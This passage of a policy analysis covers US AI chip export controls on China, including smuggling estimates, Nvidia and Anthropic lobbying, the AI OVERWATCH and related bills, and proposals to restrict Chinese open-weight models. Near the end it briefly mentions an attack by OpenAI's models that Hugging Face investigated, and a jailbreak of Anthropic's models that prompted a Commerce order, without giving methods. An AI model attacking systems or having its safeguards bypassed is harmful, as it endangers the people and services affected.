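Beijing also has reasons to favour Chinese chips, and it was slow to approve purchases of the H200 after Washington licensed them. If China's government wants companies to buy from Huawei, looser American rules might not win Nvidia's customers back. The government could let in just enough Nvidia chips to cover the shortage while Huawei expands, which would help Chinese developers without making them dependent on Nvidia for long.

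According to the Council on Foreign Relations, selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### Chips that China gets anyway

Chinese companies have gained access to restricted American chips by smuggling them into China and by renting them in data centres abroad. Smuggling breaks the export rules, but renting was often legal because the rules restricted where companies could ship chips, not who could use them over the internet. A November 2026 rule now bars Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy.

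Nobody has a full count of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from court cases, press investigations and trade records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news reports of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then allowed for undetected smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made an earlier estimate, which CNAS summarises in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025). Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, measured chips by the electricity they need.

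| Source | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000 |
| Juniewicz | Unexplained server trade through Malaysia, 2024–25 | About $3.2 billion |
| Grunewald | Smuggled and remotely used chips in 2026 | Almost half of China's AI compute |
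| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts |

An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them, which is within Epoch AI's range. The estimates are not fully independent, since Grunewald worked on two of them and Juniewicz works at Epoch AI. But all of them are large, and physical evidence supports them. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the US does not allow it to sell to China, turned up in a Shanghai data centre in November 2026. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified direct purchases by universities and research institutes as another likely route.

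Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is fair for Nvidia's business, since 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3% of what the company will make in 2026. But they would be roughly a third of China's total compute, enough for almost 40 training runs like the one in the example at once.

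The best-known rental case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that, according to Grunewald, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed ended 2023 with only $5.7 million in cash, but then signed up Alibaba as its main customer and borrowed billions. Suppliers could ship it chips without a licence because on paper it was not Chinese. US officials also suspect it of smuggling, which it denies. McGuire thinks the most important unanswered question is how many chips reached China or Chinese shell companies, which Huang did not answer at the hearing.

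### What Chinese developers say about shortages

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

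Developers who trail their rivals have some reason to blame their equipment, but Liang and Lin are more credible because they were contradicting their government's message of technological self-reliance. Chinese companies also deal with smugglers and rent expensive chips through middlemen in Singapore, which they would have little reason to do if they could get enough good chips at home.

DeepSeek trained V3 on a few thousand H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China and could legally sell there until October 2023. The company's success in January 2025 is often cited as evidence against the controls, but V3 doesn't show whether DeepSeek could have done as much without American chips. Later Chinese models may also have relied on them. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and researchers reported in November 2026 that they had found traces of Blackwell chips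 in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026).

### Why a strong Chinese model does not settle the matter

When Moonshot or Z.ai releases a model that nearly matches an American one, the export controls may have failed because Chinese chips and clever methods made up for the missing American chips. The developer may also have used American chips despite the controls. Or the controls may have worked, and the model would have been better or arrived sooner without them. The lag between Chinese and American models alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, because nobody can observe how long it would have been under different rules.

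| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The controls have failed | A company trains a frontier model on Chinese chips alone, or on far fewer chips than its American rivals, and stricter enforcement makes little difference |
| The controls have leaked | Company records show restricted American chips, and the lag grows when enforcement improves |
| The lag would otherwise be smaller | Companies with more American chips build better models than similar companies with fewer, and the lag shrinks when Washington allows more sales |

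The last two explanations may both be right, because export controls can slow a country down even if its companies find ways around them. Together, the two explanations fit the present evidence best. China makes few AI chips of its own, its developers complain of shortages, and smuggled and rented chips probably supply a large part of its compute. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months the controls add to China's lag.

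In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping H200s and the new rule restricted rentals, so some Chinese companies should lose much more compute than others. This offers an unusually good test of whether withholding chips slows Chinese AI, because researchers could compare companies that relied heavily on rented American chips with companies that already trained on Huawei's. If the first group's models fall behind in 2027, chips matter and the leaks had been weakening the controls. If neither group falls behind, either compute matters less than Amodei thinks or the companies have found new ways to get it.

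Comparing companies would be more informative than watching the overall lag, because Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation only a month earlier, and a wider gap between China and the US in 2027 could come from either change. Companies that distil heavily may also rent the most chips, which would make even this comparison harder to interpret. Above all, researchers would need to know which chips each company used and for how long. Companies that obtained chips illegally are unlikely to publish that, so the test may depend on what American investigators can learn from Nvidia's customers.

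## How warnings about China reached chip export law

Anthropic and Nvidia gave Washington opposite advice on chip exports throughout 2025 and 2026. In 2025 Nvidia got most of what it wanted. But by December 2026, Congress was close to passing three bills that Nvidia had lobbied against, and the Commerce Department had put restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies.

### The AI diffusion rule

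In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the three-tier AI diffusion rule. It let close allies buy American AI chips almost freely, barred sales to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and capped sales to most other countries, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through them. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

In a statement on 30 April, Anthropic supported the rule and asked the government to tighten it. The company wanted to lower the number of chips that buyers in the capped countries could get without a licence, because smugglers could split a big order into small ones. It also mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should focus on innovation instead of telling "tall tales".

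Anthropic's examples came from real customs cases, but those involved processors and graphics cards that a person could carry. An AI server with eight chips weighs more than 100 kilograms. Nvidia was right that people don't smuggle such servers under their clothes, but later investigations found that companies could order them and send them on to China.

BIS announced on 13 May, two days before the deadline, that it would repeal the rule. Nvidia got what it wanted, but OpenAI had also asked the government to remove the caps. President Trump was touring the Gulf that week, while American companies announced large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, two of the capped countries. The administration wanted those sales, which gave it a good reason to repeal the rule regardless of what Nvidia said.

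### H20 and H200 sales

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just under the limits the US set in October 2023. It does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but reads its memory faster, so it is much better at running models than at training them. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion.

Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales, but the Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying. The timing suggests Huang's lobbying helped, though Lutnick's remark suggests the administration might have reopened sales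 anyway to get the magnets.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20. He wanted the government to get 25% of the money from these sales, and said he had already told China's president, Xi Jinping. Introl's *The H200 Paradox* reported that BIS changed its rules to match on 15 January 2026. Officials would now consider each H200 licence application separately instead of refusing by default. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collected its 25% as an import tariff when chips made in Taiwan passed through the US.

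### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was trying to tighten the controls while the White House was loosening them. His GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries. On 5 September 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, asked Congress to leave the act out of the defence bill, warning that the act would "indefinitely pause legitimate global commerce". Four days later Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, asked Senate leaders to keep the act in the bill.

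Technology companies also disagreed about the bill, with Microsoft supporting it and Nvidia opposing it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*. Microsoft buys enormous quantities of chips, so it would have benefited from a rule that gave American buyers priority.

Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the Senate voted 77 to 20 in October to pass a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act. The vote is weak evidence of support for the chip measure, because senators were voting on the whole defence bill. The House had left the measure out of its version, which made it easier to remove when the two chambers negotiated. Nvidia campaigned against it with the White House's backing, and negotiators dropped it.

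Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the bill. Nvidia spent about that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025, including on other subjects, so he probably overstated the figure. After the bill's defeat, his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) claimed that the January rule on the H200 had adopted the core principles of the GAIN AI Act.

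### How the three bills advanced

Trump's decision on the H200 gave supporters of the controls a new reason to act. Eleven days after Trump announced it, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued against the bill, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Mast's committee approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026. In March the committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank.

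In April, Banks introduced a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more senators from each party. By mid-July Senate leaders had put all three chip bills into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that senior senators agree to add to the defence bill. *Tech* (2026), a news item that Banks's office republished, noted that the administration had still not taken a public position.

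Later that summer, Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills. White House officials had still given "technical assistance" on the text, according to *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026). Such assistance usually means commenting on how a bill would work in practice, and officials often give it on bills they don't want.

### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

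The most detailed public version is the one Mast offered in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It divides AI chips for data centres mainly by total processing performance, roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores around 15,800, below the bill's main threshold of 21,000. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000.

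| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Treatment of sales to China in the June text |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | Needs a licence, because its memory is fast |
| H200 | 15,800 | Needs a licence |
| B200 | 36,000 | Government must refuse every licence |

The main threshold is much lower for new chips. The government would have to refuse licences for any chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and scores 4,800 or more. Nvidia designed new chips for China after earlier controls, but this rule would prevent it from replacing the H200 there with a new chip of similar speed.

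For chips below the line, officials would have to send Congress the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, naming the buyer and the quantity. They would have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans or shrink America's lead in total computing power, and that the buyer would not help China's armed forces, intelligence services or surveillance, "directly or indirectly". Chinese law can compel companies to assist the security services, so officials might find it difficult to certify that last point honestly.

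The June text would let Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days, but the president could veto the resolution. In 2019 Trump vetoed three that would have stopped arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. Congress can already pass a law against a sale at any time, so the bill would mainly give it advance warning and the details of the sale. Banks's original version, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), included the 30-day wait but not the joint resolution.

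Both versions would also cancel existing licences for these chips and suspend new ones until the Commerce Department delivered a national AI strategy to Congress. Mast's text set no deadline for the strategy, so the department could prolong the suspension by working slowly. In the strategy, officials would have to assess Huang's main argument for selling to China, which is that China would make fewer chips of its own if it could buy American ones.

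The bill's best-known number, 18 months, is the length of the ban on Blackwell chips, though press accounts differ on this. Banks's office describes the 18 months as an extension of Trump's existing prohibition on exports of the most advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former national security official, interpreted the December text the same way (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Curi described the 18 months as a period for reviewing licences, which she said lawmakers had shortened from two years, but the House and Senate texts both set that review at 30 days, or 60 in summer.

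Sales might not resume automatically afterwards. Mast's June text set no end date for the ban. It only barred the Commerce Department from changing the definition of a banned chip until 24 months after the department delivered the strategy. News reports called that version a two-year ban. If negotiators only shortened the 24 months to 18, the ban would continue after that until officials relaxed it. That would explain why The Business Times wrote that the ban would last "at least" 18 months.

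The June text also let approved American cloud companies ship chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence, provided they kept most of their computing power in the US. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised this combination of congressional oversight and "faster exports to trusted allies" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*.

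### Tracking chips and restricting equipment

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smuggling. Companies that export advanced AI chips would have to track where the chips are or monitor their inventory, under rules written by the Commerce Department (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The version the House considered in June, another amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33, would start with an official assessment of which methods are reliable.

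One proposed method measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was in Malaysia and not in Shanghai. The method would not reveal who was using the chip, so it would not stop a Chinese company from renting it over the internet.

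The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, objected that compulsory chip tracking would make American technology look government-controlled. ITI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warned that this impression would push foreign customers towards other suppliers. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology supported the bill. These companies presumably hope to sell the tracking that the bill would require.

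The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. The best ones come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, so the US can't block their sale just by restricting American companies. It can still restrict them because they contain American technology, such as the light sources from San Diego in ASML's most advanced machines. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions.

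Negotiators softened the MATCH Act before December. An earlier version would have banned ASML and others from servicing restricted machines in China, but the later one would let them do so with American permission. Servicing matters because the machines need constant maintenance. ASML expects to earn about 20% of its revenue in China this year, Faisal reported. McGuire said the December version would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that companies can now sell to China.

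### Anthropic leaves the trade association

On 3 September 2026 ITI asked the House and Senate Armed Services Committees to remove all three bills from the defence package. In its letter, ITI argued that they would weaken America's position in world markets and called 18 months "an eternity". Anthropic, which supports all three, left ITI. ITI said its members broadly agreed that the bills "undermine the American tech stack".

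The letter doesn't prove that every remaining member opposed the bills. In a September 2025 letter against burdensome chip restrictions, ITI said it was expressing its members' collective opinion, not any single member's position. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that it wanted to keep the controls on advanced chips, but it stayed in ITI. It may have changed its mind or decided the issue wasn't worth resigning over.

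Anthropic's departure is strong evidence of what the company wants but weak evidence of its influence, because the bills had been in the Senate package since July. Anthropic lost an ally on other issues by leaving, though as a large buyer of computing power it might gain if fewer chips went to China.

Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the administration in late September to remove or soften the provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Warren publicly pressed Trump to keep Huang out of the negotiations.

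### Megaspeed and the November rule

Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, became a political problem for Nvidia in November. Huang resigned after reports of, among other things, a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation. The Business Times reported that prosecutors were investigating whether Megaspeed had helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, and that a federal indictment alleged it had done so. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

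On 16 November, days after Huang resigned, BIS issued a rule on remote access that took effect immediately. KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* described its two main requirements. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and similar countries must identify their end users. The rule also requires additional licences, which officials consider case by case, for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion.

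The scandal probably affected the timing of the rule more than its content. Officials rarely write a complicated export rule in a few days, and the House had already passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. The defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, so a later administration would find it harder to drop this kind of restriction.

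### Huang's testimony

Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November. On 3 December he was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. He acknowledged the smuggling and said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because inspectors visiting Megaspeed's data centres had got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

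Warren accused Huang of having lied when he said there was no evidence of diversion. "It was not a lie," Huang replied, adding that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He made the best-known of these statements in May 2025, about a month before Nvidia cut Megaspeed off. The dates are consistent with his account, but Nvidia clearly had some suspicion when it stopped selling to Megaspeed over unopened boxes. Huang also said he had never given the former executive confidential information.

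Huang's position on the three bills is unclear. Banks complained that Nvidia had spent heavily to defeat his earlier bill "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. His statements to Congress about exports are fairly close to the AI OVERWATCH Act, since he accepted that Americans should get the newest chips first and defended selling older ones to China with permission. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some of its foreign cloud customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. The Chip Security Act would require something similar.

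By then, accepting the bills would also cost Nvidia much less than it would have a year earlier. The company had stopped shipping H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the previous quarter, Faisal reported. Continuing to fight the bills during a smuggling investigation would also have looked terrible.

### The defence bill on 9 December

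Leaders in both chambers had agreed by early December to include the three bills, but still needed approval from Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. On 8 December the House and Senate published their texts. The Senate Armed Services Committee called its text "negotiated", though Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the chambers still disagreed on some points. By 9 December neither chamber had voted on the final bill. The House could vote that week, and the bill would then need the Senate's approval and Trump's signature.

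### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's record looks like proof of its influence until one compares it with what the White House wanted each time.

| Decision | Nvidia's aim | White House position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, April 2025 | Keep selling | Restrict | Restricted |
| Diffusion rule, May 2025 | Repeal | Repeal | Repealed |
| H20, July 2025 | Resume sales | Resume sales | Resumed with licences |
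| H200, December 2025 | Start sales | Start sales | Allowed with licences |
| GAIN AI Act, late 2025 | Remove | Remove | Removed |
| Three chip bills, 2026 | Remove or soften | Reportedly opposed | In the December text, softened |

In 2025 Nvidia got its way whenever the White House agreed with it, and only then. Huang may have persuaded Trump on some of these decisions, and the best evidence is his July meeting. But the administration also had its own reasons, including the Gulf sales and the rare-earth magnets. The three bills are the first case in the table where Nvidia and the White House were reportedly on the same side and Congress went ahead anyway.

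Anthropic's warnings don't explain the change, because Anthropic gave much the same warnings in 2025, when it lost. The US had also restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, before Anthropic had spent anything on federal lobbying. Many of the supporters in 2026 had no obvious reason to follow an AI company. Three conservative groups, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, asked House leaders to keep the bills. Their letter, *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association had cited the same plan a year earlier when it opposed the GAIN AI Act.

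Similar language is also poor evidence of influence. On 14 July Banks said that the winner of the AI race would "determine the future of global military superiority". Amodei's post about permanent military superiority sounds very similar, but it appeared 13 days later, so Banks can't have taken the phrase from it. He could have heard the idea from Amodei earlier or, just as easily, from colleagues who have worried about China's army for decades.

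A few signs suggest that company warnings reached the campaign for the bills. In June FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that favours tough policies on China, listed "distillation attacks" among the ways China was catching up. Anthropic had used that phrase in the title of its report four months before. The report may have given supporters another argument, but Mast had introduced his bill two months before Anthropic published it. In its April endorsement of the AI OVERWATCH Act, FDD Action relied instead on a developer at the Chinese company Alibaba, who said that America's advantage in computing power might be "one to two orders of magnitude".

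Political funding is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic began funding Public First Action, which Carson also helps lead, in February 2026. His other organisation had already supported the GAIN AI Act in September 2025, and he had endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act that December. A fund linked to Public First Action planned to advertise for Senator Ricketts, who co-sponsored the Senate bill, because he already opposed chip sales to China. Anthropic seems to have paid to help people who already agreed with it, which could keep them in office or make them more active without changing anyone's mind.

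Congress's own views explain more. The committee votes of 42 to 2 and 42 to 0 came months before Huang resigned, and the bills entered the Senate package in July. Lawfare described the AI OVERWATCH Act as part of a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy. Trump's approval of the H200 in December 2025, a success for Nvidia, made that struggle urgent because it showed lawmakers that a president could quickly undo a control they thought was settled. The approval therefore helped cause Nvidia's defeat a year later.

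The smuggling scandal probably mattered most in the last weeks of negotiation. Without it, Nvidia might have persuaded the White House to get the measures removed, as it had in 2025. The Business Times credited bipartisan criticism of Huang with pushing lawmakers to support the package, and wrote that they wanted controls more after he testified. But Scott approved the bills before the testimony began, so Huang's answers can't have persuaded him, though the reports about Megaspeed may have. Scott said in his opening statement that the committee was "of one mind" on national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

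The White House wanted a trade truce with Beijing, which worked against the bills and had also led the administration to hold off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. Lutnick's remark about magnets and Trump's message to Xi suggest that the administration treated chips as something it could trade. Banks and FDD Action presented the AI OVERWATCH Act as simply writing Trump's own ban on Blackwell sales into law, but it would also mean he could no longer lift the ban on his own as part of a deal with Xi. If Trump signs the bill, he could still offer Beijing H200 licences, but he would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and officials would have to certify that the chips would not help China's army.

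## The attempt to restrict Chinese open-weight models

While Congress tightened the rules on chip exports to China, the Trump administration argued over Chinese AI models coming into the US. In July 2026, startups feared that the administration would ban Chinese open-weight models. By late November it had not, and officials were discussing a much milder plan to make companies disclose which Chinese models they use.

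### From Kimi K3 to the September advisory

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within days the model ranked third on Artificial Analysis' main index, second on a rival index from Vals AI and first in a website-coding contest, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). On 20 July Axios reported that officials were again looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. They were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings, according to a summary in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). A year earlier, the Commerce Department had examined putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List.

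Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios pointed out that the government had no detailed safety standards for American models yet. After Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, Bessent wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, also treated Chinese distillation as theft. Bessent and Greer were objecting to how Chinese developers had made their models, so punishing Moonshot for theft would not reduce any security risk from running Kimi K3.

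OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile warning officials about powerful open-weight models. Uren noted that a source close to the administration had told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on such models every three to five months. That claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. But the source was anonymous, and "allies" could include investors or campaign groups that don't speak for either company. There is fairly good evidence that both companies raised concerns in private, but weak evidence that either asked for a ban.

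The startups sent their letters on 22 July, the day of Kratsios's accusation, and Nvidia, Microsoft and others published theirs two days later. *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (People's Daily, 2026) called the startups' letter a "vote of confidence" in Chinese open-source AI. Praise from the Communist Party's newspaper is unlikely to have helped the startups with officials who already worried about dependence on China.

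The White House dismissed talk of a ban and defended open-weight models in general, but officials kept up their accusations against Chinese developers. In August Bessent publicly asked whether the developers were "using stolen materials", according to CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026). According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the security agencies' joint advisory in September named six Chinese developers but imposed no duties on companies that use Chinese models.

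### The listings that the administration held back

Uren wrote on 24 July that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the administration had listed none over distillation by mid-October. Objections from American companies may have contributed, but the administration was already avoiding such listings before those companies objected.

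A listing normally follows an interagency panel's approval, as Stan explained, but by June 2026 the administration had still not acted on the panel's 2025 decision on DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms. It held off for fear of friction with Beijing, even though a senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations.

Trump also had a diplomatic reason to wait through the summer. He was due to receive Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, and listing Moonshot or DeepSeek in the weeks before would have put the visit at risk. The visit and concern for the startups were both reasons to do nothing, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered to officials.

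### What each tool would do to a company that already has the weights

Consider an American company that downloaded Kimi K3 in July and runs it in its own product.

| Tool | Whom it binds | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone exporting American goods, software or technology to Moonshot | None on its use of the model; it would need a licence to send Moonshot non-public technology |
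| Treasury sanctions | Americans who deal with Moonshot | It would have to end payments and contracts; the position on free use is unclear |
| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and, in some versions, their contractors | None unless it sells to the government, directly or through a contractor |
| Security warning | Nobody | Customers and insurers may ask questions |
| Rule on hosting companies | Websites that store the files and cloud companies that run the model | It could carry on with its own machines, but not with a cloud company's |
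| General ban on use | Every American company | It would have to stop |

BIS has already listed one leading Chinese AI developer, Z.ai, which was better known as Zhipu when it was added in January 2025. Eighteen months later, the listing did not stop Hugging Face from using Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's models. The list restricts exports to a developer, so *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* was wrong to describe a listing as blocking American access to the developer's technology. A listing could still deter cautious customers, such as a large bank whose legal department may prefer to avoid a blacklisted supplier.

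Treasury sanctions go further because they prohibit nearly all dealings with the target, but many users of Chinese models have no dealings with the developers. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told House investigators that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

A court ruling on cryptocurrency software suggests that the government may also struggle to sanction copies of open-weight models. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that the Treasury could not sanction some of the code behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, because nobody could own or control that code. Moonshot cannot control copies of Kimi K3 either, but it does set licence terms, unlike the creators of the Tornado Cash code. The House chairmen who investigated Chinese models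 noted that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so sanctions could affect those users more than others.

A rule on hosting companies would affect far more startups, because most rent computing power. Congress took this approach to TikTok in 2024, when it banned app stores and hosting services from carrying the Chinese-owned app but did not penalise its users. A similar law could make Hugging Face remove Kimi's files and could stop cloud companies from running the model for customers.

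The administration might struggle to impose such a rule without Congress. It would probably rely on emergency economic powers, which don't extend to "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok partly for that reason. Model weights are arguably informational materials too, but a court would have to decide.

### Why a ban would be hard to enforce

An office with a gigabit internet connection can download Kimi K3, a 2.8-terabyte file, in a little over six hours and copy it onto a few hard drives. If American websites removed the file, foreign ones could still offer it.

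Cutting off updates wouldn't help much either. When the Commerce Department banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky in 2024, it did not penalise existing customers, but they lost the updates that made the software useful. But Kimi K3 would keep working without updates from Moonshot, though it would gradually fall behind newer models.

Inspectors would also have trouble finding the models, because a free download leaves no invoice and a company can modify a model and rename it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, sold a model called Composer 2 under its own name. IANS reported that Anysphere had built Composer 2 on one of Moonshot's models, and that the public learned this only because an independent developer identified the original model.

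A ban would be easiest to enforce on the largest models. Most companies would have to rent chips to run Kimi K3, so officials could question the cloud companies that supply them. But many smaller Chinese models run on a single computer, so a ban would mainly bind well-known American companies, which have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. Criminals would ignore it, and competitors in Europe or India could keep using the models legally.

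Lawmakers would also have to decide when a modified model stops being Chinese. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill, which concerns only the Pentagon, covers "derivative models" substantially derived from restricted ones through further training, distillation, merging or compression, according to Zhou. Without this clause, a supplier could evade the rule by slightly modifying a model and renaming it. But because the clause mentions distillation, it might also cover an American model trained partly on text generated by Qwen, and developers don't always know who or what wrote their training data.

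The House chairmen compared Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment. The House intelligence committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. In the joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee argued that models are harder to trace than equipment and can take months to replace.

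They are right about tracing, but DoorDash's experience suggests that replacement is often easier than they fear. The company had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each. It estimated that one model, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Replacement would be harder for Anysphere, because it sold a product built on a Chinese model.

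### The order against Anthropic's models

The government found it much easier to withdraw American models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

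The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Some trusted organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

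The same power would not stop an American from downloading Kimi K3, since export law covers what leaves the country, not what enters it. The episode also gave startups a new reason to want their own weights, because companies that depended on Fable 5 lost it overnight through no fault of their own, while those using a downloaded Chinese model were unaffected.

### Cotton's proposals and the procurement bills

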